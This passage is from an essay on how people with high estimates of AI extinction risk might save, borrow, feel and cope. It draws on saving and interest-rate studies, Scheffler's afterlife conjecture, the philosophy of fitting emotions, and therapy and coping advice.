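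Slemrod (1990) then compared nineteen developed countries in 1981–84, in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*. After allowing for other influences, he found that saving was lower where more people thought war likely. Where an additional 10% of the population believed that a world war was likely, the private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower.

That effect looks too large for fear alone to explain. Suppose a country saves 10% of its income and one person in ten becomes convinced that war is coming. If they all stopped saving, the rate would fall only to about 9%. For it to fall by four points, many of them would have to spend their existing savings, or the rest of the population would have to become more frightened too. Some other difference between the countries may well explain part of the effect, and nineteen countries are too few to rule that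 out.

*Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) provides better evidence because it looked at individuals. It used American telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be savers, and they planned to save less in the future relative to what they already saved. This held after accounting for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. But each survey compared different people at a single point in time, so some unmeasured trait, such as a general feeling that planning is pointless, could have produced both the expectation of war and the low saving.

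### Five dollars now or $500 after the end of the world

An experiment from 2011 comes closer to testing whether people act on such a belief. Harold Camping, an American radio preacher, had announced that on 21 May that year God would take the saved to heaven and leave everyone else to suffer on Earth for five months before destroying it. If he was right, money would be worthless to both groups after 21 May.

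In the two weeks before that date, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues recruited 23 of Camping's followers outside his Bible study in California for *The Economics of Faith* (2012), along with 29 Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect a judgment day but don't claim to know when. Each person marked in private which larger sums, up to $500 and paid in four weeks, they would prefer to $5 at once. They knew that a coin toss might make their choice count for real money.

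The typical Adventist was willing to wait for $7. All but one of Camping's followers required at least $500, the highest sum on offer. If they were otherwise as patient as the Adventists, they must have put the chance of the prophecy coming true at 98.6% or more. Augenblick and colleagues also varied the chance that the choice would count, between 6% and 50%, and found no sign that higher stakes made the followers less certain.

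The sums were small, but the choices were private, so the result is hard to explain as a show of loyalty. Several participants also told the researchers that they were making larger financial decisions because of the prophecy, and journalists reported that believers were draining their bank accounts and closing their businesses. These people had adopted their belief in a way that most Americans who tell pollsters that AI will destroy humanity have not.

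But Camping's followers are a poor guide to how people with high estimates of AI risk should behave, because they were nearly certain the world would end on a specific date. Augenblick and colleagues use almost the same model of saving as the one above. Under their model, a person who sees a 1.4% chance that money will matter should save about 1.4% of their income, while a person who sees a 50% chance should save 33%.

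Researchers could offer people who fear AI a similar choice. Someone who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 50%, and otherwise doesn't mind waiting, should want at least $200 in ten years to give up $100 today. A person who gave that estimate but accepted $120 would probably not be using it to make decisions about money.

### What interest rates might reveal

People who expect to be dead in thirty years have little reason to save by lending money for that long, and neither do people who expect to be far richer by then, because both would rather spend now. If enough investors thought this way, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract them.

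Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made this argument in a forum post and then developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They argued that because real interest rates (rates after inflation) on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, either investors as a group thought AI would not transform the world for decades, or the market was badly wrong. An investor who sees a 50% chance of extinction within thirty years would want about 2.3 percentage points more interest per year to make up for the risk of not being alive to be repaid. If this belief is common, its effect on rates should be easy to see.

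One objection is that people don't behave like this. A critic on another forum compared life to a card game in which a losing player should play as if the remaining cards can still rescue them. Someone who borrows heavily because they expect the world to end will be in serious trouble if it doesn't, so even pessimists may go on saving for the futures in which they survive. The saving model partly supports this critic, since under it a person with even odds should save a third less but not start borrowing.

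Others doubt that abundance would raise rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If the benefits come as medical treatments that don't exist yet, for example, people may want to save for them rather than spend more on today's goods. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a newer model by Maresca, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls to almost zero. His earlier model had predicted upward pressure on rates. Because his two models predict opposite effects, we can't infer much from low rates about what investors expect from AI.

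Investors seem to react to AI news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines American government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term interest rates fell around these releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected human-level AI sooner.

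This is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument predicts if the releases made investors more afraid of extinction or more hopeful of abundance. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average fall would mean that investors lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, good or bad, by about 0.1 percentage points, or expected slightly slower growth. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss other explanations. AI may enrich people who already save a lot and want safe places to put their money, or investors may expect it to improve the government's finances. The data don't show which of these explanations is right.

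Investors could be wrong about extinction, even if bond prices did show that they thought it unlikely. Someone who trusts their own high estimate over the market's should find long loans cheap, because they see a good chance of never having to repay them. Yanni asked, among other changes, about taking out a mortgage on terms the buyer would normally refuse. A fixed-rate mortgage with payments the buyer can afford on an ordinary salary would be a fairly safe way to act on the belief, but a buyer who borrows more than they could repay if the world doesn't end could lose their home.

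## Is despair a fitting response to the belief?

A person can check a pension decision against their risk estimate with a little arithmetic, but feelings are harder to check, partly because people who argue about them are often arguing about different things. Suppose a researcher who puts the risk at 60% is in despair. Her sister says that despair will make her ill, and a colleague says that she owes it to other people to keep going. Both may be right, but she can still reply that the situation really is that bad.

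The sister is talking about whether despair is useful, the colleague about whether it is morally acceptable, and the researcher about whether it is fitting, meaning whether it represents its object correctly. Fear, for example, fits what is dangerous, and admiration fits people who are admirable.

In 2000, the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson warned against concluding that an emotion misrepresents its object because it would be wrong to feel it. They called this mistake the moralistic fallacy. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rational Sentimentalism* explains that, on their view, a racist joke can be funny even though people have moral reasons not to be amused by it. Yao replies that some moral criticisms of emotions don't make this mistake, but the basic distinction between whether an emotion is fitting and whether it is morally right to feel is widely accepted.

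In *Dimensions of Emotional Fit*, Mason takes an example from D'Arms and Jacobson. A recently widowed parent may have a moral reason not to feel all the grief that would fit the loss, because so much grief could harm the children, but this reason doesn't make the loss any smaller. Similarly, the sister has given the researcher a reason to get out of her despair if she can, but no evidence that humanity will survive.

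The researcher's despair may mean that she has given up on humanity's survival, or that she feels nothing she does in the meantime is worth doing. Her estimate bears directly on survival, but to conclude that nothing she does is worth doing, she also needs to believe that her actions matter much less if humanity has no future.

### Thirty days after your death

The best-known defence of that idea is *The Afterlife* (Scheffler, 2012), a set of lectures by a New York University philosopher that became the core of his book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). Scheffler asks us to imagine that we will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. He thinks most people would feel profound dismay, even though they wouldn't be there to see it, and many would lose interest in what they are doing now. A cancer researcher, for instance, might see little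 point in working towards a cure that is decades away.

Some of the dismay would be for friends and relatives, who would die violently and early. Scheffler sets that aside by turning to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than twenty-five years. Everyone alive can still live a full life. But James imagines people losing interest in almost everything, including sex, and her narrator finds that even books, music, food and wine rarely give him pleasure.

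Scheffler finds the core of this plausible. He predicts that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, and calls this the "afterlife conjecture", where "afterlife" means other people living on after one's own death. He suggests that we think of a good life as having a place in a continuing human history, so even reading a novel or eating an excellent meal might be less rewarding if that history were about to end.

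He then points out that everyone now alive will die fairly soon, and hardly anyone treats this as a catastrophe or gives up cancer research because of it. Yet he thinks the same people would be devastated to learn that nobody would come after them. He concludes that, in one respect, the existence of strangers who haven't been born matters more to us than our own survival, because more of what we value depends on it.

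Scheffler is predicting how people would react, and their reaction could be wrong. To bring out what they would believe, he imagines a drug that makes people in the infertile world falsely believe that humanity will continue. He expects them to see the drug as a poor substitute for a real future, which suggests that they think their activities need the future itself and not only a belief in it. He admits that they might be mistaken about this. He finds that implausible for cancer research, but he is less certain about a historian who loses interest in Bulgarian military history.

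### Would they be right to lose interest?

Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt replied to the lectures in the same book. According to a review of *Death and the Afterlife* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wolf agrees the news would be disorienting but sees no good reason why people shouldn't in time "snap out of it". She thinks they could still make beautiful things, learn and help one another.

Wolf and Scheffler disagree about a scene in the film *Annie Hall*, in which nine-year-old Alvy Singer won't do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because that day is billions of years away. Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point if the end were coming soon after Alvy's death. Wolf thinks Alvy should do his homework either way.

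Scheffler suspects that the distant end doesn't bother us because we hardly know how to think about billions of years. That might explain our calm, but not why a nearer end should make homework pointless when a distant one doesn't. The distant end has bothered some people. Torres (2026) recounts in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* how Bertrand Russell lamented in 1903 that the death of the solar system would bury everything humanity had achieved. Russell went on writing and campaigning for more than sixty years.

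Frankfurt argues that whatever we value for its own sake would keep its value. An artist, for example, could take great satisfaction in painting something marvellous even if nobody would be around to admire it for long. He also suggests that we want the human race to continue simply because natural selection gave us that desire. But a desire can evolve without being mistaken, as parental love presumably did.

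Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, answers that people can go on thinking an activity valuable and still lose the motivation to do it. He imagines Frankfurt alone on an island that will sink soon after his death, before anyone can find what he has written. Altshuler suspects that most of us wouldn't write a reply to Scheffler in that position. But the island has no readers at all, so the example is better evidence that writers need an audience than that they need a future one.

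*Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, by Timmerman, gives an example that avoids this problem. Alice is carving an ice sculpture for an exhibition that will last one night. No one will photograph it, and the guests won't discuss it with anyone else. While she is working, she learns that the whole human race has become infertile. Timmerman thinks it would be a mistake for her to value the sculpture less, because the same people will see it and enjoy it just as much. He adds that people whose work did lose its point could often find something as good to do. A cancer researcher, for example, could fight extreme poverty and save children who are already alive.

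Timmerman still thinks that people should lament the end of humanity, even if their own lives turn out no worse. The world will contain far less good than they had reason to expect, and many will lose something they had built their lives around, such as the prospect of children. He compares them to a family who spend years preparing to visit the Louvre, which burns down the night before they planned to go. They have a better holiday as a result, but they are right to be sorry about the museum. On this view, the man who expects AI to improve his life on average can fittingly grieve for the present world, and his grief doesn't imply that his life is pointless.

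The claim that unborn strangers matter more to us than our own survival is weaker than it looks. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, compares it to a mistake a desert traveller might make. She has apples and oranges but no water. She can survive losing all the apples, but if she then loses the oranges too, she will die. It would be wrong to conclude that the oranges were worth more, because she could have lost them first and survived on the apples. People in the infertile world likewise face both their own deaths and the absence of anyone to follow them, so they may be horrified by the combination.

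The philosopher Mark Johnston raises another objection in his *Boston Review* review of Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife*. If each generation's life got its value from the next, as early investors in a Ponzi scheme get their money from later ones, the last generation's life would have no value, and so neither would anyone else's. Scheffler can reply that he never said all value depends on the future.

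### Which activities need a future?

The table sorts some ordinary activities by how much they would lose if humanity ended soon after one's own death.

| Activity | Where its value comes from | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer research | A cure that may be decades away and would help many generations | Most of its value |
| Raising a child | The child's life now, the relationship, and the adult the child may become | A good deal, though not the childhood itself |
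| Writing a play | The work itself, today's audience, and a tradition that others will carry on | Disputed |
| Friendship | The company of someone who is alive now | Little, though friends may have fewer shared interests to enjoy |
| A good meal | Pleasure and company | Nothing obvious, though Scheffler isn't sure |
| Relief from severe pain | The end of the pain | Nothing |

The critics have the stronger argument about meals. The evidence that people would stop enjoying them is mostly James's guess as a novelist, and her characters have other troubles. Hiller points out that they hoard goods because no younger generation will look after them in old age, which is partly why their society breaks down. Scheffler anticipates a similar objection and supposes that robots could care for the last generation, but he finds it incredible that people would then face the end calmly. He is probably right,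 but people who are very upset about the end of humanity can still enjoy meals.

### A risk is not a certainty

A risk of extinction makes a long project less likely to succeed, but it doesn't make the project pointless, as an asteroid that was sure to arrive could. Suppose a researcher is working on a cancer cure that would arrive after the most dangerous years for AI. A 20% risk of extinction reduces the good she can expect the cure to do by a fifth, and a 60% risk reduces it by three fifths. At 95%, a twentieth remains, though at that level of risk she would probably do more good on other work.

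One could object that people need confidence in the future, and that this confidence might collapse long before the risk reached 95%. The Cold War is a rough test of this, because many Americans in 1983 thought a world war was likely, and nothing like the apathy in James's novel followed. But they may have expected humanity to survive such a war, and many had probably given the question little thought before pollsters asked.

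In another way, the prospect of an AI catastrophe is worse than that of the asteroid. In Scheffler's scenario, the person who hears the news still lives out a normal life, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill them early, along with everyone they love. He says that the early deaths of our loved ones alone would fill us with "horror and dread". People with high estimates therefore don't need his theory to justify fear or grief.

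People with high estimates of AI risk may also lose interest in long projects because they expect to die sooner themselves. Altshuler notes that people choose projects partly by how much time they think they have, so news of an early death upsets many plans even if everyone else will live on. Someone who drops a twenty-year project because they expect to die in ten may be right to do so, and their decision doesn't show whether the project mattered to them only if there would be future generations.

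Some high estimates of AI risk concern a future in which AI replaces humanity. In a footnote, Scheffler asks whether a new species of nonhuman persons would make up for our disappearance. He thinks it might be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours, but doubts that it would seem as good as our survival.

The people in James's novel believe that nothing can be done, but Scheffler thinks we can help humanity survive real threats such as climate change and nuclear weapons. He calls it a stroke of good fortune that, although we can't survive our own deaths, the future we depend on is partly under our control. If he is right about how much we depend on it, someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is preventable has a stronger reason to try to prevent it, even though the same argument makes cancer research look less worthwhile.

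### Despair at 20%, 60% and 95%

Philosophers often begin with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "standard account" of hope. On this account, to hope for something is to want it and believe it is possible but not certain. Someone who puts the risk at 95% can therefore hope for a good outcome, just as someone who puts it at 20% can.

The standard account doesn't explain why two people who both want humanity to survive, and both put the chance at 40%, can respond differently, one with hope and the other with despair. Some philosophers therefore add that a hopeful person must see a way for the good outcome to happen and treat it as a genuine possibility. Nate Soares meets this condition despite his high estimate of the risk, because he thinks people could still stop the AI race. The Indian doctor who saw no way to affect the outcome could also meet it, by hoping that other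 people will succeed.

Moellendorf argues in *Hope and Reasons* that we may hope only when we have adequate reasons, but are never required to, except perhaps as a remedy. If so, the person at 40% who doesn't hope needn't be making a mistake. But not hoping is different from despairing, if despair means treating survival as already lost.

Despair about survival isn't a fitting response to a 20% risk of catastrophe. A person who despairs treats survival as lost, when it is four times as likely as catastrophe. Fear can be fitting, because a one in five chance of everyone dying is terrible.

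It makes sense for someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 60% to expect the worst and be very sad about it. But a patient with a 40% chance of recovery would be wrong to think of herself as already dead, and the despairing researcher is making much the same mistake about humanity.

For someone who puts the chance of survival at 5%, giving up on it comes close to fitting, though people reasonably hope that a medical treatment will work at those odds. If the 5% is the chance of a particular treaty, the person can picture how things might go well and perhaps help bring it about. They have much less that is specific to hope for if it is only the chance that their whole view of AI is wrong. Low mood may also have made the estimate more pessimistic, in which case it is poor support for the despair.

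Even a 95% estimate doesn't imply that life in the meantime is pointless. The person can still see friends, eat well, relieve someone's pain and look after a child. Showing that none of this is worth doing would take a much stronger claim than Scheffler's, since he thinks friendship and relief from pain would still matter in a world without a future.

### Does calm show that someone hasn't understood?

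Some people suspect that anyone who is calm about a high risk hasn't really taken it in. We would suspect the same of a man who said his house was probably on fire and then carried on as usual. They have a serious argument. The mother who was hit hard by news that a friend's spouse had a 1% chance of dying wasn't overreacting. If a 1% risk to one person merits dread, a 20% risk to everyone surely merits more.

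Mason's account of emotions supports this. A fitting emotion must be in proportion to its object, and its strength includes how much it holds a person's attention and moves them to act. Mason describes someone who sees that she has done something very wrong but feels little urge to make amends, so her guilt is too weak. Likewise, if a man says there is a 50% chance that everyone will die but hardly thinks about it and does nothing, his fear is too weak for what he says he believes, and perhaps he has only assented to the claim.

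No feeling can grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake. A 20% chance of eight billion deaths is an expected 1.6 billion deaths, yet a parent whose only child is in mortal danger may already be about as frightened as a person can be. If fear had to be strictly proportional, the most panicked person in the world would fall short by almost as much as the calmest. Strict proportion therefore gives no reason to criticize calm people in particular.

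People can meet a looser standard, such as fearing greater dangers more than lesser ones. Mason allows that a range of strengths of emotion may be proportionate. The account also concerns episodes of emotion, which can be fitting without lasting all day, just as a joke is still funny after we stop laughing.

Luisa Rodriguez told Spencer Greenberg on the 80,000 Hours podcast that these problems probably deserve more worry than we give them, and asked how much anxiety would be the right amount. Greenberg answered mainly that alarm prepares the body for drastic action and is unhealthy as a permanent state, even interfering with digestion. He added that athletes who care only about winning still rest. These are good reasons not to live in a state of alarm, but they concern whether fear is useful and don't answer Rodriguez's question about how much of it the danger warrants.

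People can be calm about a danger because they don't understand it, because they have lived with it for years, or because they are calm by temperament. A surgeon may have steady hands during an operation that kills one patient in five, and nobody concludes that she doesn't know the odds. What people expect to happen and what they do about it are better evidence of their understanding than their mood is. The father who lectures on global catastrophes is seldom troubled, but he thinks about the danger every day, so he clearly hasn't overlooked it.

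Someone completely indifferent to the possible deaths of billions of people would be missing something morally important, so being calm might still seem callous. But terror benefits the people in danger only if it leads to help, and someone who is too terrified to help does less for them than a calm person who does. Parents may even have a moral reason to be less afraid than the danger merits, because their children, like the widowed parent's, could suffer from the full force of what they feel.

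## What advice on coping exists, and does it work?

Most written advice on living with a high estimate of AI risk comes from people who hold one, and they usually recommend what worked for them. Therapists have added methods that help with other kinds of distress. Nobody seems to have tested any of this in a controlled trial with people who fear AI, so the support for it comes mainly from argument, personal experience and studies of other groups.

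### Death with dignity

Much of the discussion goes back to an essay Eliezer Yudkowsky published on 1 April 2022. He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment and that people should instead aim to help it "die with dignity". The date left some readers unsure whether he meant it. A comment he endorsed explained that the title was a joke, and so was the last answer, where he half pretends that the whole essay is a joke.

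Yudkowsky used "death with dignity" to mean working to improve humanity's chance of survival, which is nearly the opposite of its usual sense of accepting death and no longer fighting it. He measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds (the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving) adds one unit. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% therefore earns about as much dignity as raising it from 50% to 67%.

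Yudkowsky chose this measure partly to keep people motivated. Someone who thinks survival is nearly impossible will expect to fail if their goal is to save humanity. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* says they can change their psychology (which is very hard), persuade themselves that some plan will probably work, or change their goal. Yudkowsky changes the goal to making survival more likely, which a person can achieve even if everyone dies.

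Yudkowsky also wanted to discourage desperate reasoning. People who can't bear the odds may assume that some obstacle isn't real, because otherwise everyone is doomed, and then do the same with the next obstacle. If a plan needs four such assumptions, each independent and with a 30% chance of being true, the chance that all four hold is less than 1%. He similarly objected to lying or committing crimes to save the world, because such schemes would almost certainly fail and would destroy the trust that people need to work together.

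Some readers found the essay steadying. One compared reading it to falling out of an illusion and noticing the ground underfoot, and found the ground a more joyful place to live. Another stopped assuming that experts had the problem under control and decided to work on it. But the essay made one reader cry, and another wondered whether to live only for pleasure. A computer science student at MIT, who had been choosing a career along with two friends, wrote that the essay had persuaded two of the three not to work on alignment.

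Readers' prior beliefs probably explain part of the difference. The advice gave people who had lost hope a reason to continue, but people who thought the odds of survival were fair heard from a prominent authority that they were close to zero. The advice makes most sense for someone who believes the odds are that low. A person who puts the risk at 25%, like the median respondent at the Summit on Existential Security, expects humanity to survive and has less need for a goal that allows for failure. *Success without dignity* disputes the near-zero odds, arguing that humanity might get through with luck and that every improvement in the situation helps.

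### Other ways to face bad odds

In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), Jeffrey Ladish kept Yudkowsky's strategy but renamed it, because "dying with dignity" made him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He preferred an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which an "out" is a card that could still save a losing player. A player who is far behind should plan for drawing that card, however unlikely, because playing safe will almost certainly lose. Ladish thought this approach let people keep hoping without misjudging their chances.

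Commenters pointed out that card players can often work out their outs. Nobody knows what the outs are for AI, so people might stake everything on a plan that could never work, or ruin a better one they hadn't noticed. Ladish had partly anticipated this, and wrote that playing to one's outs might mean spending most of one's time looking for them.

So many people responded to Yudkowsky that Scammell and DivineMango collected their advice in *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (2022), which they updated in April 2023. Duncan Sabien suggests that people judge themselves by whether they did their best, so that even a catastrophe can't destroy their self-respect. John Wentworth enjoys the difficulty of alignment, as he would enjoy a cliff with no clear path up. Some of the advice conflicts, with TurnTrout seeing no reason why a rational person has to be glum about a probably doomed world,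 while others defend sorrow and fear as rational responses.

Scammell and DivineMango leave these disagreements open and tell readers to look for what suits them, and to see a professional if they may be having a mental health crisis. This is sensible, but someone in distress may not be able to tell which advice suits them. For example, a person who already feels responsible for everything could easily pick Wentworth's challenge when they need a holiday.

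### Normal life and emergencies

Mowshowitz advises even people with very high risk estimates to keep living a normal life. He himself thinks AI that matches or exceeds people would very likely destroy everything of value if someone built it reasonably soon. But he expects that living as if there were no tomorrow would be fun for days or months and then feel empty, because people would begin to dread a future they hadn't prepared for. He also expects that they would find it harder to admit a mistake after giving up so much for the belief. He still encourages people to wait a little less before doing the things they most want to do.

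His argument depends more on timing than on the size of the risk. Suppose a woman puts the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 90%, with the same risk each year. By her estimate, she has a 79% chance of getting through the next year and about an even chance of getting through the next three. Three years is long enough for debts and neglected friendships to cause her trouble. If she expected everyone to die within three months, few of his reasons would apply.

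Timing also matters for how hard people should work. Anna Salamon has talked with hundreds of people as they came to take extreme AI scenarios seriously, and has seen this make it harder for them to rest. Some agonise over buying a hot cocoa because the money could do something important. Others go to the beach because avoiding burnout is on their to-do list, and then can't enjoy it.

As Scammell and DivineMango summarise her advice, an emergency can justify borrowing from the future, for instance by working to exhaustion. AI is an emergency in an important sense, but for most people, burning out now wouldn't do more good than working at a pace they can keep up.

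Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a researcher can work 45 hours a week indefinitely, or 70 hours a week for ten weeks and then, burnt out, only 10. The sprint puts her 250 hours ahead, but she then falls behind the steady pace by 35 hours a week, so she loses her lead in a little over seven weeks. The sprint makes sense if Parliament votes in week ten on a law she could influence, but not if the danger will last for years, however great it is.

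Yudkowsky worked hardest when he thought humanity's chance of survival was around 50%. He burned himself out to some degree and doesn't regret it. Doubling the odds of survival raises the chance by 17 percentage points when it starts at 50%, but by only 0.1 points when it starts at 0.1%. By 2022 he thought the odds were so poor that he could be kinder to himself.

People may also drive themselves too hard because they believe they must save the world personally. *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help* calls this belief delusional. Its author works to prevent a catastrophe, but thinks success will take small contributions from many people and rejects blame if others don't make theirs.

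### Is the fear about something else?

Late in 2022 a forum writer called Valentine argued that many people who dread AI are distracting themselves from another pain, much as an alcoholic does by drinking. In his view, their thoughts about AI keep the body in a state of alarm, and the alarm makes the thoughts feel more urgent. He had been through this himself in 2015 and 2016, and it led to severe depression. He advised people to notice when the thoughts return, pause for a few seconds to feel what is happening in the body, and then carry on, doing this gently and a little at a time.

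Valentine argued that if someone's body is in a state of emergency when their survival doesn't depend on what they do in the next few minutes, they aren't perceiving their situation accurately. He didn't deny that AI is dangerous. A commenter gave the example of someone locked in a room who will die of thirst in a few days unless they find the five-digit code to the door. At one second per attempt, trying every code would take about 28 hours, so the person has good reason to feel some urgency. Someone else replied that panic would still get in the way. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that a person who panics has misperceived their situation.

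Many readers objected that Valentine was generalising from his own case. Some of them thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity but didn't recognise the inner life he described. Other readers said the advice would once have helped them a great deal. It could suit people whose fear of AI is really distress about something else, whatever their risk estimate, but they may not know this about themselves.

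Two of his other claims are harder to defend. He said that people can't usefully work on AI risk until they have dealt with the pain, though frightened people have surely done plenty of good work. He also blamed the addiction for people's need for an answer about the real danger, which makes his theory almost impossible to refute. One reader, who already limits how much they think about AI for their health, felt awful and helpless after reading the post. They thought it taught people to distrust themselves, when it was meant to cure that habit.

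### Deciding to stay sane

Journalists and readers often ask Yudkowsky how he copes, and he gives three answers in *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025). As a fiction writer, he considers the character who goes mad because the world is ending a cliché, so he chooses not to behave like that. He also tries not to turn the end of the world into a story about his own feelings, and he simply decides to stay sane.

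The decision rests on Yudkowsky's view that people do some things because they expect themselves to do them. A woman who keeps telling herself that anyone in her position would fall apart may be making her own breakdown more likely. He compares his method to getting out of bed by picturing himself doing it. The picture serves as a plan, so he doesn't have to deceive himself about what is likely to happen. He doesn't claim that this removes suffering, and he thinks medication is probably better when the problem is brain chemistry.

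His own risk estimate is extremely high, so his methods don't require a low one. But he doubts that more than a few other people can use them. Raymond Arnold, who had asked him to write them down, said that similar remarks had helped him be less melodramatic. Another commenter objected that people also need to know what to do. Someone who has always wanted to leave a mark on the world, for example, may have no idea how to live if the world won't survive. The reply was that staying still and dying quietly is a better plan than going mad, and that anyone who thinks of a better one can switch to it.

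Another comment illustrates why testimonials are weak evidence for this kind of advice. The commenter once asked a woman with anorexia whether she had considered not being anorexic, and two weeks later she thanked them for helping to cure her. The commenter expects the same question to be profoundly unhelpful to more than 95% of people with the illness. If the few people it helped were the only ones to write about it online, it would look like an excellent treatment.

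### Why weighing the evidence can fail

Cognitive behavioural therapy treats distress partly by changing the thoughts that contribute to it, and therapists often ask clients to weigh the evidence for a worry. For example, a man whose friend hasn't answered a text may conclude that the friend no longer likes him. On weighing the evidence, he may remember that the friend is always slow to reply and invited him to dinner last week. He feels better because he sees that the thought was probably false.

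Spencer Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that reviewing the evidence in therapy is unhelpful for most people who fear an existential catastrophe. They have usually thought about it a great deal already and concluded that the danger is serious. Going over it again gives them no new reason for comfort, and a therapist who insists on it may seem not to have understood them.

Weighing the evidence can still help with narrower beliefs. A client who puts the risk at 40% may also feel certain that everyone will die, or that taking a weekend off could determine whether they do. The first belief contradicts his estimate, and the second is almost certainly false. He could give up both without changing his estimate.

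Other methods don't try to change the person's estimate of the risk. David Burns, who helped to popularise cognitive behavioural therapy, asks clients to imagine a dial that controls how much of an emotion they feel. He found that patients sometimes resisted treatment because they thought the therapist wanted to turn their fear down to zero, and that seemed wrong to them. When Greenberg asked Luisa Rodriguez where she would set the dial, she said at once that she would turn her fear far down, though not to zero, even though she had been inclined to think constant fear was proportionate to the danger. The exercise separates how much fear the danger deserves from how much she wants to live with, but it doesn't include a method for reducing the fear.

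Greenberg himself suggests acceptance for many people, though not resignation. He describes a patient who will probably die within a year but can improve her chances with treatment. She can stop telling herself that this can't be happening and still do everything possible to survive. If she denied the danger, she might skip the treatment, and the thought she was avoiding might keep coming back.

He explains the benefit of acceptance in terms of expectations. A person who had $10,000 and lost $3,000 to a scam feels terrible about having $7,000, while a person who had $4,000 and unexpectedly received $3,000 is delighted with the same balance. Likewise, someone who keeps measuring their life against the eighty safe years they once expected will feel the loss every day. Acceptance means letting that expectation change. It is useful at any risk estimate above zero, but harder for a parent who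 must accept the possible death of a child.

Therapists can use behavioural activation with people who feel that nothing is worth doing. The client lists activities they used to enjoy, predicts how much they will enjoy each one now, does it, and then rates it. Depressed people usually enjoy the activity more than they predicted, which gives them a reason to try the next one. Greenberg calls this one of the most effective treatments for depression. Clients don't have to settle whether life has meaning or what will happen to humanity for it to work.

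### News and guilt

Greenberg also has advice for people who check the news compulsively. He subscribes to a service that sends him one general news story a day, and often finds that even that one isn't worth reading. For AI news, his *Advice for Living in A World Being Changed by AI* (2026) recommends following a few reliable sources that don't publish too much and ignoring the rest. People who trust their sources to tell them about anything important can stop watching for it themselves. Someone whose job is to respond to new AI models will need more news than this, but probably doesn't need to check it at midnight.

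He suggests replacing the scrolling with something that meets the same need. If a person opens social media because they are tired, a walk or a call to a friend may rest them better, but an hour of useful work won't rest them. People who are worried about AI can also give time or money to organisations that try to reduce the danger.

Guilt is harder to replace because it often works as a motivator. Greenberg borrows Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his podcast, as the source of a distinction between "dirty fuel", such as harsh self-criticism, and "clean fuel", such as curiosity, rewards or the company of colleagues. Many high achievers rely on self-criticism and fear they would get nothing done without it, so he suggests trying other motives on small, low-stakes tasks.

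Guilt also tends to make people work longer hours, which may not help them achieve more. Greenberg treats output as roughly the product of hours, efficiency and the importance of the task. If a researcher works 10% longer and becomes 15% less efficient, she achieves about 6% less.

### Which advice has anyone tested?

Greenberg also asked survey respondents what had helped them. Those who had tried therapy, medication or talking with friends and family were especially likely to name these among the most helpful things. That is a reason to try them, but it doesn't show how well they work, because people tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many would have felt better a few months later anyway.

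Some respondents felt relief once they began working on the problem, which fits the evidence on behavioural activation, but people may also start such work because they already feel better. The work can also bring new colleagues, whose company may help more than the work itself. Working on the problem doesn't reliably bring relief, since the survey found trouble switching off, guilt and burnout among people who already had such jobs.

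The most specific claim of a benefit comes from Rethink Wellbeing, which runs free support groups based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Its operations lead wrote in a 2026 comment that results from earlier groups suggested the programme could add four to eight productive hours a week, but did not mention a comparison group. The participants were effective altruists and other ambitious altruists, not specifically people in AI safety. The organisation planned to make people in AI safety one of its main priorities for groups starting in November 2026.

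The figure looks high compared with another rough estimate. A forum writer used an AI model to estimate that the AI safety field loses 6% to 7% of its total output to mental health problems. If both numbers were right, the people who joined the groups must have been losing far more output to these problems than the average worker in the field, or their gains must have come from something other than better mental health. Neither number is reliable enough to use for planning.

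There is better evidence on treating fear of cancer coming back, which resembles fear of AI in that the danger is real and no therapist can rule it out. In ConquerFear, an Australian trial published in 2017, researchers randomly assigned 222 people who had finished cancer treatment to either relaxation training or a therapy that drew partly on acceptance. The therapy taught people to direct their attention, worry less about their worrying, check for symptoms sensibly, and spend time on what they valued. It reduced their fear more than relaxation training did, and the difference remained six months later.

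The therapy has much in common with Greenberg's advice on acceptance and news. But the participants were free of cancer when they joined, and many could expect to stay well, unlike someone who thinks catastrophe is more likely than not. In CanTalk, a British trial of 230 people with advanced cancer and depression, adding cognitive behavioural therapy to usual care did not reduce depression. The two trials differed in too many ways to show that acceptance works better than cognitive therapy, but they give reason not to assume that a standard treatment will help when the bad news is true.

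Treatment can help only people who seek it. One coach with nearly five years' professional experience had received about a dozen enquiries from effective altruists outside conferences, while an online directory for the community listed 80 coaches and therapists. Some people may not know that such help exists. Others may want a therapist who already understands the subject and won't need to be convinced that they aren't in a cult.

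### When coping becomes avoidance

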